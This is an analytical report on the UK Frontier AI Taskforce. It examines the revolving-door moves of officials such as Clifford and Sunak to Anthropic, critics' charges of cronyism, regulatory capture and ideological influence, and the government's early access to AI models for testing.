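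Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected instead that someone who takes inside knowledge of a policy as sensitive as AI to a private company soon after leaving government gives that company a huge advantage. The Greek news site Dnews reported his remarks in *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* ("Revolving doors"). His argument applies less to what Clifford learned as the Prime Minister's adviser, because Clifford had left that post 13 months earlier and AI policy changes quickly. It applies more to what Clifford knew as chair of ARIA, a post he still held. Clifford's contacts in government will probably stay useful for longer than his knowledge from either post.

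Darling also thought the appointment would hurt British start-ups, which would compete for public contracts against a company whose lobbyist was well connected in government. The head of the Startup Coalition, which represents such companies, welcomed the news and joked that Anthropic was the "most British-coded major lab". Darling quoted this as a sign that the sector was too content to depend on American companies, but it suggests that many of the people he wanted to protect did not feel threatened.

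Onwurah had asked what assessment officials had made before they let Clifford keep his post, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald described the assessment but did not publish it, and did not answer the second question. He said he had confidence in the conditions, but had also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen BIST's handling of conflicts of interest.

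### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Sunak's appointment went through a more formal process. At the time, former ministers had to seek advice from an official watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), before taking a job. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee's letter to Sunak, describes a paid, part-time role advising Anthropic's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends. Sunak said he would donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. He took a similar role at Microsoft, as PYMNTS reported.

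ACOBA first considered whether the job could be a reward, and concluded that nobody could reasonably see it as one. Sunak had been the driving force behind the summit, but he had never met Anthropic alone as Prime Minister. He had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a round table with other companies in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular, and the government signed its agreements with the company after he left office.

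This is good evidence that Sunak did not favour Anthropic alone. It is weaker evidence that he did not favour the whole industry, because a lenient policy towards every developer would not have appeared as a decision about any one of them. The committee accepted that some of his policies could be seen as helping companies such as Anthropic. It also relied on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and the company told it.

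The committee was not very worried about inside information, because Sunak had left office 14 months earlier and both the government and the technology had changed since then. It was more worried about his influence. Governments were still debating how to regulate AI, and the committee thought that any contact a former Prime Minister made with the British government on Anthropic's behalf would inevitably look like lobbying.

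It therefore set five conditions. Sunak may never use privileged information from his time in office. The other four conditions lasted for two years from the day he left. He could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts involving the government. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not on matters that conflicted with his work as Prime Minister.

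The two years began in July 2024, so these limits expired in July 2026, about nine months after the public learned of the job. Parliament's ban on paid lobbying applies to Sunak for as long as he is an MP.

ACOBA also advised Sunak's former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, who wanted to work in Anthropic's external affairs team. It saw a clearer danger in this job because the company was building up its British business and hoped to sell to the government. He had to avoid approaching ministers, officials or special advisers on Anthropic's behalf about government policy.

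### Different rules for ministers and advisers

Codes of conduct required former ministers, civil servants and special advisers (political staff whom ministers appoint) to follow the committee's advice. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and divided its work between the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who now deals with former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which deals with former officials and special advisers.

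The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology treated Clifford, who was neither a minister nor a civil servant, as a direct appointee of the Secretary of State. Clifford had to declare his interests under a code written for board members of public bodies. McDonald's officials used the same code for the ARIA post in 2026.

| | Sunak, former minister | Clifford, unpaid adviser and board chair |
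|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the conflict | An outside committee | The department he worked with |
| Main question | What he could do for a company after leaving office | What he could do for a company while still in post |
| Limits after leaving | Two years on lobbying, contracts and contact with government | Ten weeks on his investment work, under his 2025 terms |
| What the public saw | The full advice, once the job was public | A summary, after MPs had asked for it |

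If Clifford had been a minister who left in July 2025, a ban like Sunak's would have stopped him lobbying the British government until July 2027, including for most of his first year at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have published a similar ban for him, and McDonald's conditions apply only while he remains at ARIA.

There is a case for lighter rules. Unpaid advisers usually come from business and expect to return, and few would give up two years of work for a three-month post such as Clifford's summit role. They also lack ministers' formal powers.

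But an adviser without formal powers may still have a lot of influence. Clifford's AI plan for Keir Starmer's government led to a £500 million fund for British AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. Many junior ministers never achieve as much. A rule based on what someone worked on, and for how long, would make more sense than one based on whether they were a minister.

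### Where the others went

Sunak and Clifford are weak evidence of what usually happens, because journalists write about former officials who join AI companies and rarely about those who don't. Dnews mentioned Clifford's move alongside those of Nick Clegg, who went to Meta in 2018, and George Osborne, who went to OpenAI, but neither Clegg nor Osborne had anything to do with the Taskforce. A fairer test would be to check where each of the twelve people in the 2023 table works now.

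| Latest known position | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a developer | 1 | Clifford |
| On the board of the non-profit that controls a developer | 1 | Christiano, at the OpenAI Foundation |
| Still in public service | 1 | Hogarth, who has also remained an investor |
| University or non-profit | 1 | Bengio, at Mila in 2025 |
| Job in 2026 not established | 8 | Ilott, Collins, Keast-Butler, van Someren, Stokes-Lampard, Gal, Krueger, Black |

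Only Clifford is known to have taken a job with a developer. A critic could reasonably count Christiano as well, because he now helps to oversee OpenAI, which he left in 2021, though he is not an employee there.

At least one or two of the twelve later moved to AI companies, but the table has no later employer for eight of them, which is too little data for a reliable rate. Counting only the four known cases would give two out of four, which is misleading because a move to a famous company is much easier to find than a decision to stay put. Most of the eight are senior enough for their employers to be public knowledge, and a move to an AI company by the head of GCHQ, for example, would probably have been noticed. Checking their official biographies could fill in much of the table.

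The table also leaves out people close to the work. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, now has a post at Oxford. Irving had left the government by August 2026, and it is unclear what job Leung held in 2026.

The biggest gap is the research staff, most of whom the Taskforce never named. AI companies' pay made them the most obvious next employers for these researchers. If many of them went back, a count of twelve mostly senior figures would not show it. The government could publish how many researchers had left for AI companies without naming them.

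### What a later job can show about earlier decisions

Clifford's new job counts against his work in 2023 only if he hoped for something like it at the time and that hope changed what he did. The appointment doesn't prove either, but it can make both somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on whether Anthropic would have hired him anyway.

An official's later job at a company is weak evidence that he favoured it if the company would have been nearly as likely to hire an impartial official. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an official favoured a company. If the company later hires 20% of the officials who favoured it and 15% of those who did not, learning that it hired him should raise the observer's estimate only to about 13%. If it still hires 20% of those who favoured it but just 2% of those who did not, the estimate should rise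 to 53%.

Clifford seems much closer to the first case. By 2026 he had negotiated an international agreement, advised two Prime Ministers and chaired a research agency. Any developer that wanted to work with governments would have found him useful, whether he had been easy or difficult to deal with at Bletchley. A company might prefer someone who had been difficult, because other governments would take him more seriously.

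The delay of nearly three years between the summit and the appointment further weakens the inference. For part of that time, Clifford worked for a different government on a different subject. In 2023 he could hardly have known that Anthropic would make him an offer. He might have hoped more generally for a career in the industry, which would have encouraged him to be kind to every developer. Such bias is difficult to detect because no developer is treated worse than its competitors, so none has a reason to complain.

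It would help to know when Anthropic first raised the idea of a job. Sunak told the committee that the company had contacted him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, by which time he could no longer make government decisions. The date of Anthropic's first approach to Clifford is not public. Officials heard of his plans on 31 July 2026, but he may already have been talking to the company for some time. A message about a job from the autumn of 2023 would be far stronger evidence than the job itself, but none has come to light.

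The absence of a later job does not show that an official was impartial either. An official may have gone easy on a company in 2023 in the hope of a job offer that never came. In the table, he would look the same as an official who had never wanted one.

These careers may matter more for the people in government now. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* asked how such moves affect political decision-making "while it is still happening", though it accepted that the effect was hard to measure. In 2023 few British officials had seen a colleague join a leading AI developer, but the officials who deal with Anthropic today have seen it hire a former Prime Minister, his chief of staff and his summit negotiator.

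## What critics said and how well their arguments hold

Critics made most of their arguments in the autumn of 2023, before anyone could know where the Taskforce's people would work next. They pointed to the jobs, investments and funders these people already had. Some thought ties to technology companies had compromised the Taskforce. Others feared that large companies would capture AI regulation, or that a movement preoccupied with human extinction had won over the Prime Minister. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a member of the Lords committee, worried that the advisory board had too little expertise beyond AI and security.

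Critics often made several of these complaints at once. Each needs a separate answer, because a company that wants profits and a movement that wants to save humanity would not usually push a government in the same direction.

### Cronyism

The Citizens published its report in October 2023, shortly before the summit, and Byline Times ran an article version. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Taskforce drove the summit's agenda and was responsible for Britain's wider AI policy.
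2. Several of its members had ties to technology companies, or to effective altruism, which rich people from the technology industry finance.
3. People with such ties tend to put the companies' interests first.
4. The Taskforce was therefore likely to serve the companies at the public's expense.

Most of what The Citizens reported about people's careers and funding is correct. Christiano ran a team at OpenAI, and two of DeepMind's founders invested in Clifford's firm. The Citizens linked to an announcement from Bengio's institute as evidence of Google's support for it. The mistakes are mostly about what these people did in government and what their ties meant.

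| What the critics wrote | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The Taskforce was "driving the summit agenda" | The government announced the summit's subject on 10 August, four weeks before it named the advisory board. Clifford helped to plan the summit, but in a separate post |
| The Taskforce was "responsible for AI oversight" | It could not give a company orders, and ministers were developing regulation separately |
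| Clifford was "deep in Google money" | Two of DeepMind's founders invested in his firm. The Citizens gave no evidence that Google did |
| Christiano and the Taskforce were cosying up to OpenAI | AI companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models by June. Christiano joined the board in September |
| Krueger "personally received" about $2.3 million | Byline Times added the word "personally" to The Citizens' list of grants, which does not show his own income |

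The Citizens also treated advisers as if they made the decisions. It called Christiano, whose post was only advisory, an "integral part" of the Taskforce and complained that "those in charge" were too close to the industry. Advice can still matter a great deal, but showing that Christiano's did would require finding out what he recommended and whether officials followed it, which The Citizens did not do.

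Elsewhere, Byline Times treated loose associations as financial interests. It linked Bengio, through ServiceNow, to the Crown Prosecution Service, which had invested £9 million in work by DXC, a ServiceNow partner. That money is several steps removed from Bengio and has nothing to do with testing AI models. Byline Times also noted that Christiano was a director of Ought, which received $5 million in 2022 from a fund belonging to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. This may reflect badly on Ought, but it gave Christiano no reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

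The Citizens made no finding about Hogarth or his shares in AI companies, although he was the person who could most plausibly have made money from the Taskforce's decisions. Byline Times quoted the government's assurance that Hogarth would deal with his conflicts, then moved on by asking, "What about the rest of the group?" The report also has no findings on the three security officials and the doctor who made up most of the seven-member board, so it makes the board look much closer to the industry than it was.

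The best reply to the cronyism charge is that a tie to an AI company gives someone a motive but doesn't show that they acted on it. The Citizens' main evidence that anyone acted on such a motive was the summit's focus on distant risks, which has several other possible explanations.

Its demand for more openness was much better founded. It asked why the government's published assurances about conflicts of interest covered Hogarth but not the other members, and the Lords committee later criticised DSIT for disclosing too little even about him. Critics had a stronger case against Clifford in 2026, when Darling and others objected to his job at Anthropic.

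### Regulatory capture

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor of machine learning, warned the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Hogarth was giving evidence in the same session, but Lawrence was not talking about him or anyone else in the Taskforce. A peer had asked how language models would develop over the next three years. Lawrence's answer amounts to this:

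1. A few large technology companies dominate the market for advanced AI.
2. They want to keep their systems closed, because open software helps newcomers to disrupt them, as it once helped Google to compete with Microsoft.
3. Governments have to decide how far to let companies release open models, which anyone can download and change.
4. There is therefore a serious danger that the large companies will bend those rules in their own favour.

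Lawrence immediately added that there were "serious and important points" about keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. Capture is hard to spot because a company that wants to shut out competitors can make the same security argument as an official genuinely worried about cyberattacks.

Later in the hearing, Lawrence described the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that the only way to handle the technology was to back large technology companies. Lawrence feared this would lead to "autocracy by the back door". He was nonetheless "very supportive" of putting a team like the Taskforce close to senior ministers. He asked why defence officials were not doing the security work and complained that ministers were overlooking experts they already had. He had advised the government for seven years and felt "a little annoyed" to hear how little expertise it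 supposedly had.

Lawrence also shows why lists of ties can mislead. Lawrence's links to DeepMind and Amazon would make him a suspect witness by the standard The Citizens applied to Bengio, yet he gave the peers one of the bluntest warnings they heard about big technology companies.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, went further and warned the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". This advice was not neutral, because investors in smaller AI companies have their own reasons to want fewer rules. A government could be too generous to either side of this debate, and the committee noticed that both had organised. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted openness.

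Hogarth had owned shares in Anthropic, which develops closed models, and Stability AI, which releases open ones, and he gave the peers arguments against both approaches. He said closed models were opaque and could let the richest companies get further ahead. He also said that companies releasing open models had business reasons too, that nobody could recall a model once it was released, and that criminals had already adapted open image models to generate child sexual abuse material. His evidence did not simply favour the closed developers, though one hearing can't show what he advised in private.

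#### What the Lords committee concluded

In February 2024 the committee described three ways policy could come to favour a few companies. Companies could lobby for it. Officials who lacked technical knowledge could come to rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. Officials and advisers could also fall into groupthink, in which one view dominates because nobody systematically challenges it. On groupthink, the committee cited Parliament's work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war.

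Unlike lobbying, expert advice can favour AI companies without anyone intending it. Suppose officials must decide which tests a model should pass before release, and all the experts they consult learned to test models at the same three companies. The experts will probably recommend the tests those companies already run. A new competitor then has to build the same tests before it can sell anything, even though nobody lobbied or held shares in those companies. This explanation fits the Taskforce better than cronyism does, because it does not require any adviser to be corrupt.

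The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing", but it did not identify a policy that a company had already captured. It thought officials needed more outside expertise, so it did not want the government to distance itself from the industry. It recommended measuring how new policies affected competition, assigning people to argue against proposals, training officials and consulting the public on technical standards. Despite its concern about capture, it also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies.

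When the committee asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what DSIT was doing about capture, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies and proposed no stronger safeguards. Donelan, the Technology Secretary, relied on staff declarations of interest in her written response. These can reveal shareholdings, but they would not show that the staff had all learned the same approach.

According to Computer Weekly, Stowell complained that the government had done too little to protect competition or guard against capture in important public bodies. Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that the government was pursuing a balanced strategy. Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November, after a change of government (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

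Hogarth had given a better answer the previous September, when he told the peers that the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity". If officials are vulnerable because they lack technical knowledge, hiring people who have it helps protect the government. Ten researchers who can test a model themselves are harder to mislead than one. But hiring does less to prevent groupthink when the recruits come from the same few places, so the committee was right to ask for people whose job was to disagree.

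### Ideology

On 14 September 2023 Politico published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which linked the Prime Minister's growing interest in extreme risks to effective altruists. Byline Times later referred its readers to Politico for concerns about the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano co-founded. Set out step by step, the charge is:

1. Between the spring and autumn of 2023, the government's main concern about AI moved from economic opportunity to extreme risk.
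2. People and organisations with links to effective altruism gained posts and partnerships in the new Taskforce.
3. Many effective altruists give high priority to the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.
4. The movement therefore helped to bring about the change in policy.

The government did move towards "safety first" after its White Paper. When the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Camrose whether it had, he replied, "I do acknowledge that", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. He thought the White Paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, but denied that its content had. The Taskforce did also have links to effective altruism, since Open Philanthropy had funded several of its partners.

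The dates weaken the claim that these appointments changed Sunak's mind. In May 2023 he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared the same month. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, 11 days before the government named Hogarth as chair and three months before it named the advisory board. Christiano and Krueger may have strengthened the policy, but their appointments came too late to have started it.

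Sunak had other reasons to worry. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" that June, after hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed the extinction statement. Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak could therefore have become worried without hearing from effective altruists.

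Effective altruists may still have influenced Rishi Sunak through ordinary public persuasion. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money. If Sunak read the statement and found it convincing, the movement had helped to persuade him openly, as trade unions and newspapers try to do. Critics can fairly complain that a few donors made one side of the argument much more prominent. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blames donations from technology billionaires for making fringe beliefs respectable, and concludes that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". Donations can explain how such groups had the staff to make their case, but they don't explain why ministers believed it.

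Hogarth also told the peers that the Taskforce had started with national security because experts were warning of greater risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, a reply that did not depend on any view about extinction. He cited the WannaCry cyberattack, which he said cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. The deputy National Security Adviser and the head of GCHQ, who both sat on his board, could take such threats seriously without subscribing to effective altruism.

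A critic could think Sunak had the emphasis wrong without claiming that anyone had misled him. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that AI safety was important but that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee largely agreed with her and called fears about existential risk "exaggerated", though it would not rule out lesser catastrophes. Dame Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, thought the work was still balanced and that only the public rhetoric had changed.

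### Profit or conviction

The Citizens blamed the summit's agenda on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Its report links to Politico's article, so the two are not fully independent sources for the charge of ideological influence.

The charges that advisers were driven by profit and by conviction partly conflict. Suppose a test suggests a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer wants to release it anyway. An adviser who cares about the developer's profits will look for reasons to call the result inconclusive, while one who fears a catastrophe will want to delay the release, whatever it costs the company. Evidence that Bengio or Christiano sincerely feared AI therefore makes it less likely that they were quietly helping developers, so critics can't simply add the two charges together.

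The same facts can support either charge. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on how people use data, told the Lords committee that the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk "shaped largely by big tech firms". Politico attributed much the same agenda to the influence of effective altruists.

The two explanations can be combined. If talk of distant risks suits the companies that dominate the market, sincere believers may serve those companies without meaning to. Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both the churches and the illegal sellers. The Citizens argued that large companies gained by diverting attention from their "present transgressions" and making it harder for competitors to follow them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the related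 point that effective altruism and longtermism, which emphasises the distant future, receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

The point about attention is plausible. Ministers have limited time, and a summit about dangerous future models is more comfortable for a developer than one about copyright or biased hiring software. But the government kept funding other work. In the hearing, Lawrence mentioned £30 million for a research hub on responsible AI, which he thought the press had ignored. Funding was still uneven, since the AI Safety Institute was due to get £100 million over two years.

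The argument that rules keep out small competitors is weaker for Britain in 2023, because the promises made at Bletchley were voluntary. Some critics also accused the companies of wanting to escape regulation. Both accusations could be true, since a company might want strict rules on future models and loose ones on today's products. But the claim that the companies got what they wanted becomes very hard to test if any amount of regulation counts as proof.

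Later American politics also complicates the claim that talk of catastrophe helps big technology companies. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and an opponent of heavy regulation, argued that public distrust of AI was "manufactured", according to Fortune (2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that wanted strict rules or even a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Sacks was attacking the same movement that British critics had accused of helping those companies. A halt, like the pause that Bengio supported, would hurt the leading developers, so talk of catastrophe suits them only up to a point.

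### Narrow expertise

Harding's criticism was simpler, and she made it to Hogarth directly in the September 2023 hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Her argument was:

1. AI raises ethical and social questions as well as technical ones.
2. The advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, meaning charities, unions and campaign groups.
3. Experts from one field are likely to miss problems that people from other fields would notice.
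4. The Taskforce would therefore struggle to design good safeguards.

Harding made good use of one of Hogarth's own examples, the Warnock report of the 1980s, which led to Britain's laws on fertility treatment and embryo research. Hogarth had just praised it as an example of the state understanding a new technology. Harding pointed out that Dame Mary Warnock "was a philosopher, not a biologist". It sounded to her as though Hogarth was building a "single-discipline" team.

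Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and said he would announce more board members. He called the problem one of "sequencing" and said the Taskforce would tackle security first while building its capacity in other areas. He also said Helen Stokes-Lampard, the doctor on the board, could speak for patients who arrive having used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves. Harding accepted that this answered her question, but asked him to reflect on the wider social problems.

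He had a fair point about the order of work, since an ethicist would not have helped much with finding out whether a model could write malicious software. The argument is weaker for deciding what to test. A cybersecurity expert can measure how dangerous a hacking tool is, but has no special ability to judge whether the next month would be better spent testing hacking tools or software that rejects disabled job applicants. The advisory board existed to guide such choices.

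Harding could have strengthened her case by citing two recent decisions by ministers. In July, they had closed the AI Council, which had advised them since 2019. Three days before the hearing, they had also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked on the responsible use of data and AI. Camrose later said that the government needed more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. Even so, ministers lost two sources of broader advice in the same summer they created a new board mostly of AI and security experts.

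On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter with the digital rights charity Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said it had marginalised the people most affected by AI, such as workers who could be fired by an algorithm. The letter concerned the summit's guests and agenda, not the Taskforce's board. In its defence, the government could cite its consultation events and the civil society groups it had invited, but it held those events after setting the summit's objectives.

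The government's defenders had a strong practical argument. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute told the peers that because companies did most of the leading work, the government "cannot do what we have always done". She had worked in a government department and knew how hard it was to find people who understood such problems. Ben Brooks of Stability AI also welcomed Hogarth's appointment. His praise is less valuable because Hogarth was a shareholder in Stability AI, but Brooks was willing to criticise the policy too, and wanted the government to support smaller, open models as well as those from the "two, three or maybe four companies" at the frontier.

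Harding could have agreed with all of this, because a government that needs people who understand AI can also appoint other advisers. Shortages and high salaries explain why Hogarth found it hard to hire AI researchers, but not why the board had no ethicist. Britain had plenty of philosophers, and a seat on an advisory board costs little. In February 2024 the committee was still urging the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the AI Safety Institute.

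## Whether the ties gave AI companies influence

A list of ties shows who was in a position to help the companies. To find out whether anyone did, one has to look at particular decisions and ask five questions about each:

1. What did the developers want beforehand?
2. What did the government decide?
3. Did a person with a tie to a developer take part?
4. What else could explain the decision?
5. Would the decision probably have been different without that person?

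The most important question is whether the government would have made the same decision without the adviser. Suppose a former employee of an AI company advises the government to test models for hacking skills, as her old company hoped, and the government agrees. If GCHQ had already recommended the same tests, her advice made little difference, however friendly she still was with her old colleagues.

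Companies can also influence a decision without help from anyone inside the government, because a chief executive can talk to the Prime Minister directly. Evidence that the companies influenced a decision is not enough to show that the ties did, so the two claims need separate ratings.

Four decisions are worth testing in this way: changing the name and focus to "frontier AI", choosing which risks to study first, relying on voluntary access to models, and not passing a binding law.

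### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked experts how companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people such as congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most, and six came up most often.

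| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and other events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or work with researchers whose views reach officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
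| Media capture | Shape news coverage through sponsorship and friendships | 7 |

British critics wrote most about the revolving door, which is not among the six. Some interviewees thought it was not yet a major problem in AI, while others expected it to become one once governments had rules to enforce.

The study by Wei and colleagues is a good guide to where to look for company influence in Britain, but it is not evidence that companies had any there. The researchers asked about American policy, and only one of the interviews was with an expert at a British think tank. They did not choose their interviewees at random, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, one of the Taskforce's partners. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

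Newer research covers Britain more directly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, including some from the months around the Bletchley summit. They found ten revolving-door cases, three of them British. In four of the ten, two in Britain and two in the United States, the official still had a stake in a company while in office.

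These counts show what journalists reported, and the researchers did not try to measure how much capture had taken place. The two people who read each article at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The study counts a revolving-door move as a mechanism of capture whether or not the person changed a policy. Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly, requiring a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest.

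Relying on companies for expertise may matter more for the Taskforce than any of these moves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on technology regulation, raises the same concern as the Lords committee about officials who lack technical knowledge, and notes that the companies they turn to for it are "not disinterested".

### From foundation models to frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors, came out in July 2023. Wei and colleagues' references list Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project among its authors. The government used the word "frontier" to describe the summit's subject on 10 August and added it to the Taskforce's name on 7 September. Leung and Siddarth both later joined the Taskforce.

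An employee of at least one developer therefore helped spread the term shortly before ministers adopted it. Leading developers also used it in the name of their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But nobody has shown that officials took the word from the paper. Leung joined the Taskforce a month after the change, so she could not have promoted the term from inside before then. Papers that company staff write with academics may well affect officials' vocabulary more than former employees do.

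It is less clear that the leading developers gained from the word "frontier". "Foundation models" includes small and free models as well as the largest ones, whereas "frontier AI" focuses officials' attention mainly on a few companies, including OpenAI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared almost the opposite, that companies would get rules imposed on the businesses that use AI models instead of those that build them. Another described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by narrowing its definition of an advanced model. A narrow definition helps a company whose models fall just outside it, but almost any definition would have included OpenAI's.

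The new emphasis could still help the developers by drawing attention away from their present conduct, as The Citizens argued. Similarly, an AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that a focus on generating text and images lets AI's uses in policing, war and surveillance go ignored.

Not every AI company liked the new emphasis. Ben Brooks of Stability AI wanted more support for smaller, open models. Five days after the change of name, he told peers that France had put €40 million into open-source development since the Taskforce was set up, according to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023).

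The government would probably have focused on the most capable models whoever it hired, since Sunak was worried about extreme risks before he made the appointments. Companies may have contributed to that worry, because the heads of three leading developers had signed the statement on extinction. But they signed it publicly, and any influence it had on Sunak did not depend on anyone in the Taskforce.

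### The risks the Taskforce studied first

The best evidence of informal influence comes from Hogarth. When explaining to Baroness Harding why the Taskforce had put security first, he said that "people inside the frontier community" had started to point to problems with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

He did not say who these people were, but they probably included company researchers, because he had told the peers a few minutes earlier that private companies now defined the frontier. This is agenda-setting as Wei and colleagues use the term, whether or not anybody meant to help a company. The British expert they interviewed described companies holding workshops and presentations for policymakers that frame which harms of AI matter most. Officials who learn about a technology mainly from the people who build it are likely to start with the dangers those people know best.

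AI companies had already studied some of these dangers. Hogarth mentioned that OpenAI had published a safety report on GPT-4 and that DeepMind had assessed how people might misuse AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Government tests on similar questions would have been familiar to the companies but not necessarily welcome, because a finding that a model helps hackers is bad publicity for the company selling it.

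Security advice is the main rival explanation for the Taskforce's priorities. Hogarth had also cited expert warnings about national security, though he did not name those experts either. In October the government published two reports on AI's risks, one by its scientists and one by the intelligence services, and Donelan later described both to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The reports show that security officials shared the Taskforce's concerns, but not that those officials raised them first, because the Taskforce had chosen its priorities before the reports appeared.

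The other witnesses at Hogarth's hearing give some idea of what different advisers would have chosen. Jean Innes, of the Alan Turing Institute, listed three short-term risks: mass disinformation, effects on jobs and large-scale cyberattacks. Neil Lawrence said he had chaired a group that suggested projects for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf. Its ideas involved public services, such as the call centres that answer people's questions to government, and it "did not have a defence idea".

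The choice of experts seems to have affected the Taskforce's priorities. Most people would probably have included cyberattacks, but different experts might also have included jobs, disinformation or public services from the start.

Ties to AI companies did not necessarily shape people's priorities. The concerns they had held throughout their careers are a better predictor than who had paid them. Lawrence had ties to Amazon and DeepMind, but his group's ideas were quite different from Hogarth's. The head of GCHQ had no stated tie to a developer and would presumably have been happy with Hogarth's ideas.

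### What the developers promised

At London Tech Week in June 2023, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the British government access to their models. Descriptions of the promise varied. *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*, an article in The Decoder, described access for "research and security purposes". Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* described early access to new foundation models. Hogarth's September report called it "deep model access" that would let his researchers evaluate the models without constraint.

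None of these phrases settles what the testers would be able to do. The answer affects what they can find out.

| What the developer allows | What testers can learn |
|---|---|
| Using the finished product | What an ordinary user could get from it |
| Using it with the safeguards switched off | What it could do for someone who gets past them |
| Training it further | What a skilled attacker could add to it |
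| Examining its internal workings | Something about why it behaves as it does |

The Frontier AI Taskforce was arranging enough computing power for its researchers to do the last two. But computing power does not let researchers study the inside of a model that its developer will not hand over, and Clifford told MPs that the government was not asking for model weights. Testers also need to know how long they will have before a model's release and whether they may publish their findings, which the June announcements did not settle.

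### What the testers received

In November 2023 the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that leading companies, including Google DeepMind, would partner with the new Institute. Six weeks later Donelan told MPs that the Institute had tested some existing models but no next-generation models, because those were not ready.

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had begun testing models before release, according to its *Third progress report*. In May it confirmed that it had tested "a frontier model" before the developer deployed it. It also described "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to say more later.

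The developers had therefore kept their promise at least once within a year. But in its May report, the Institute did not name the model or the company, or say how long the testers had, what they were allowed to do or whether the developer changed anything as a result. The Institute had a reason to describe the companies' cooperation generously, since it needed them to keep cooperating.

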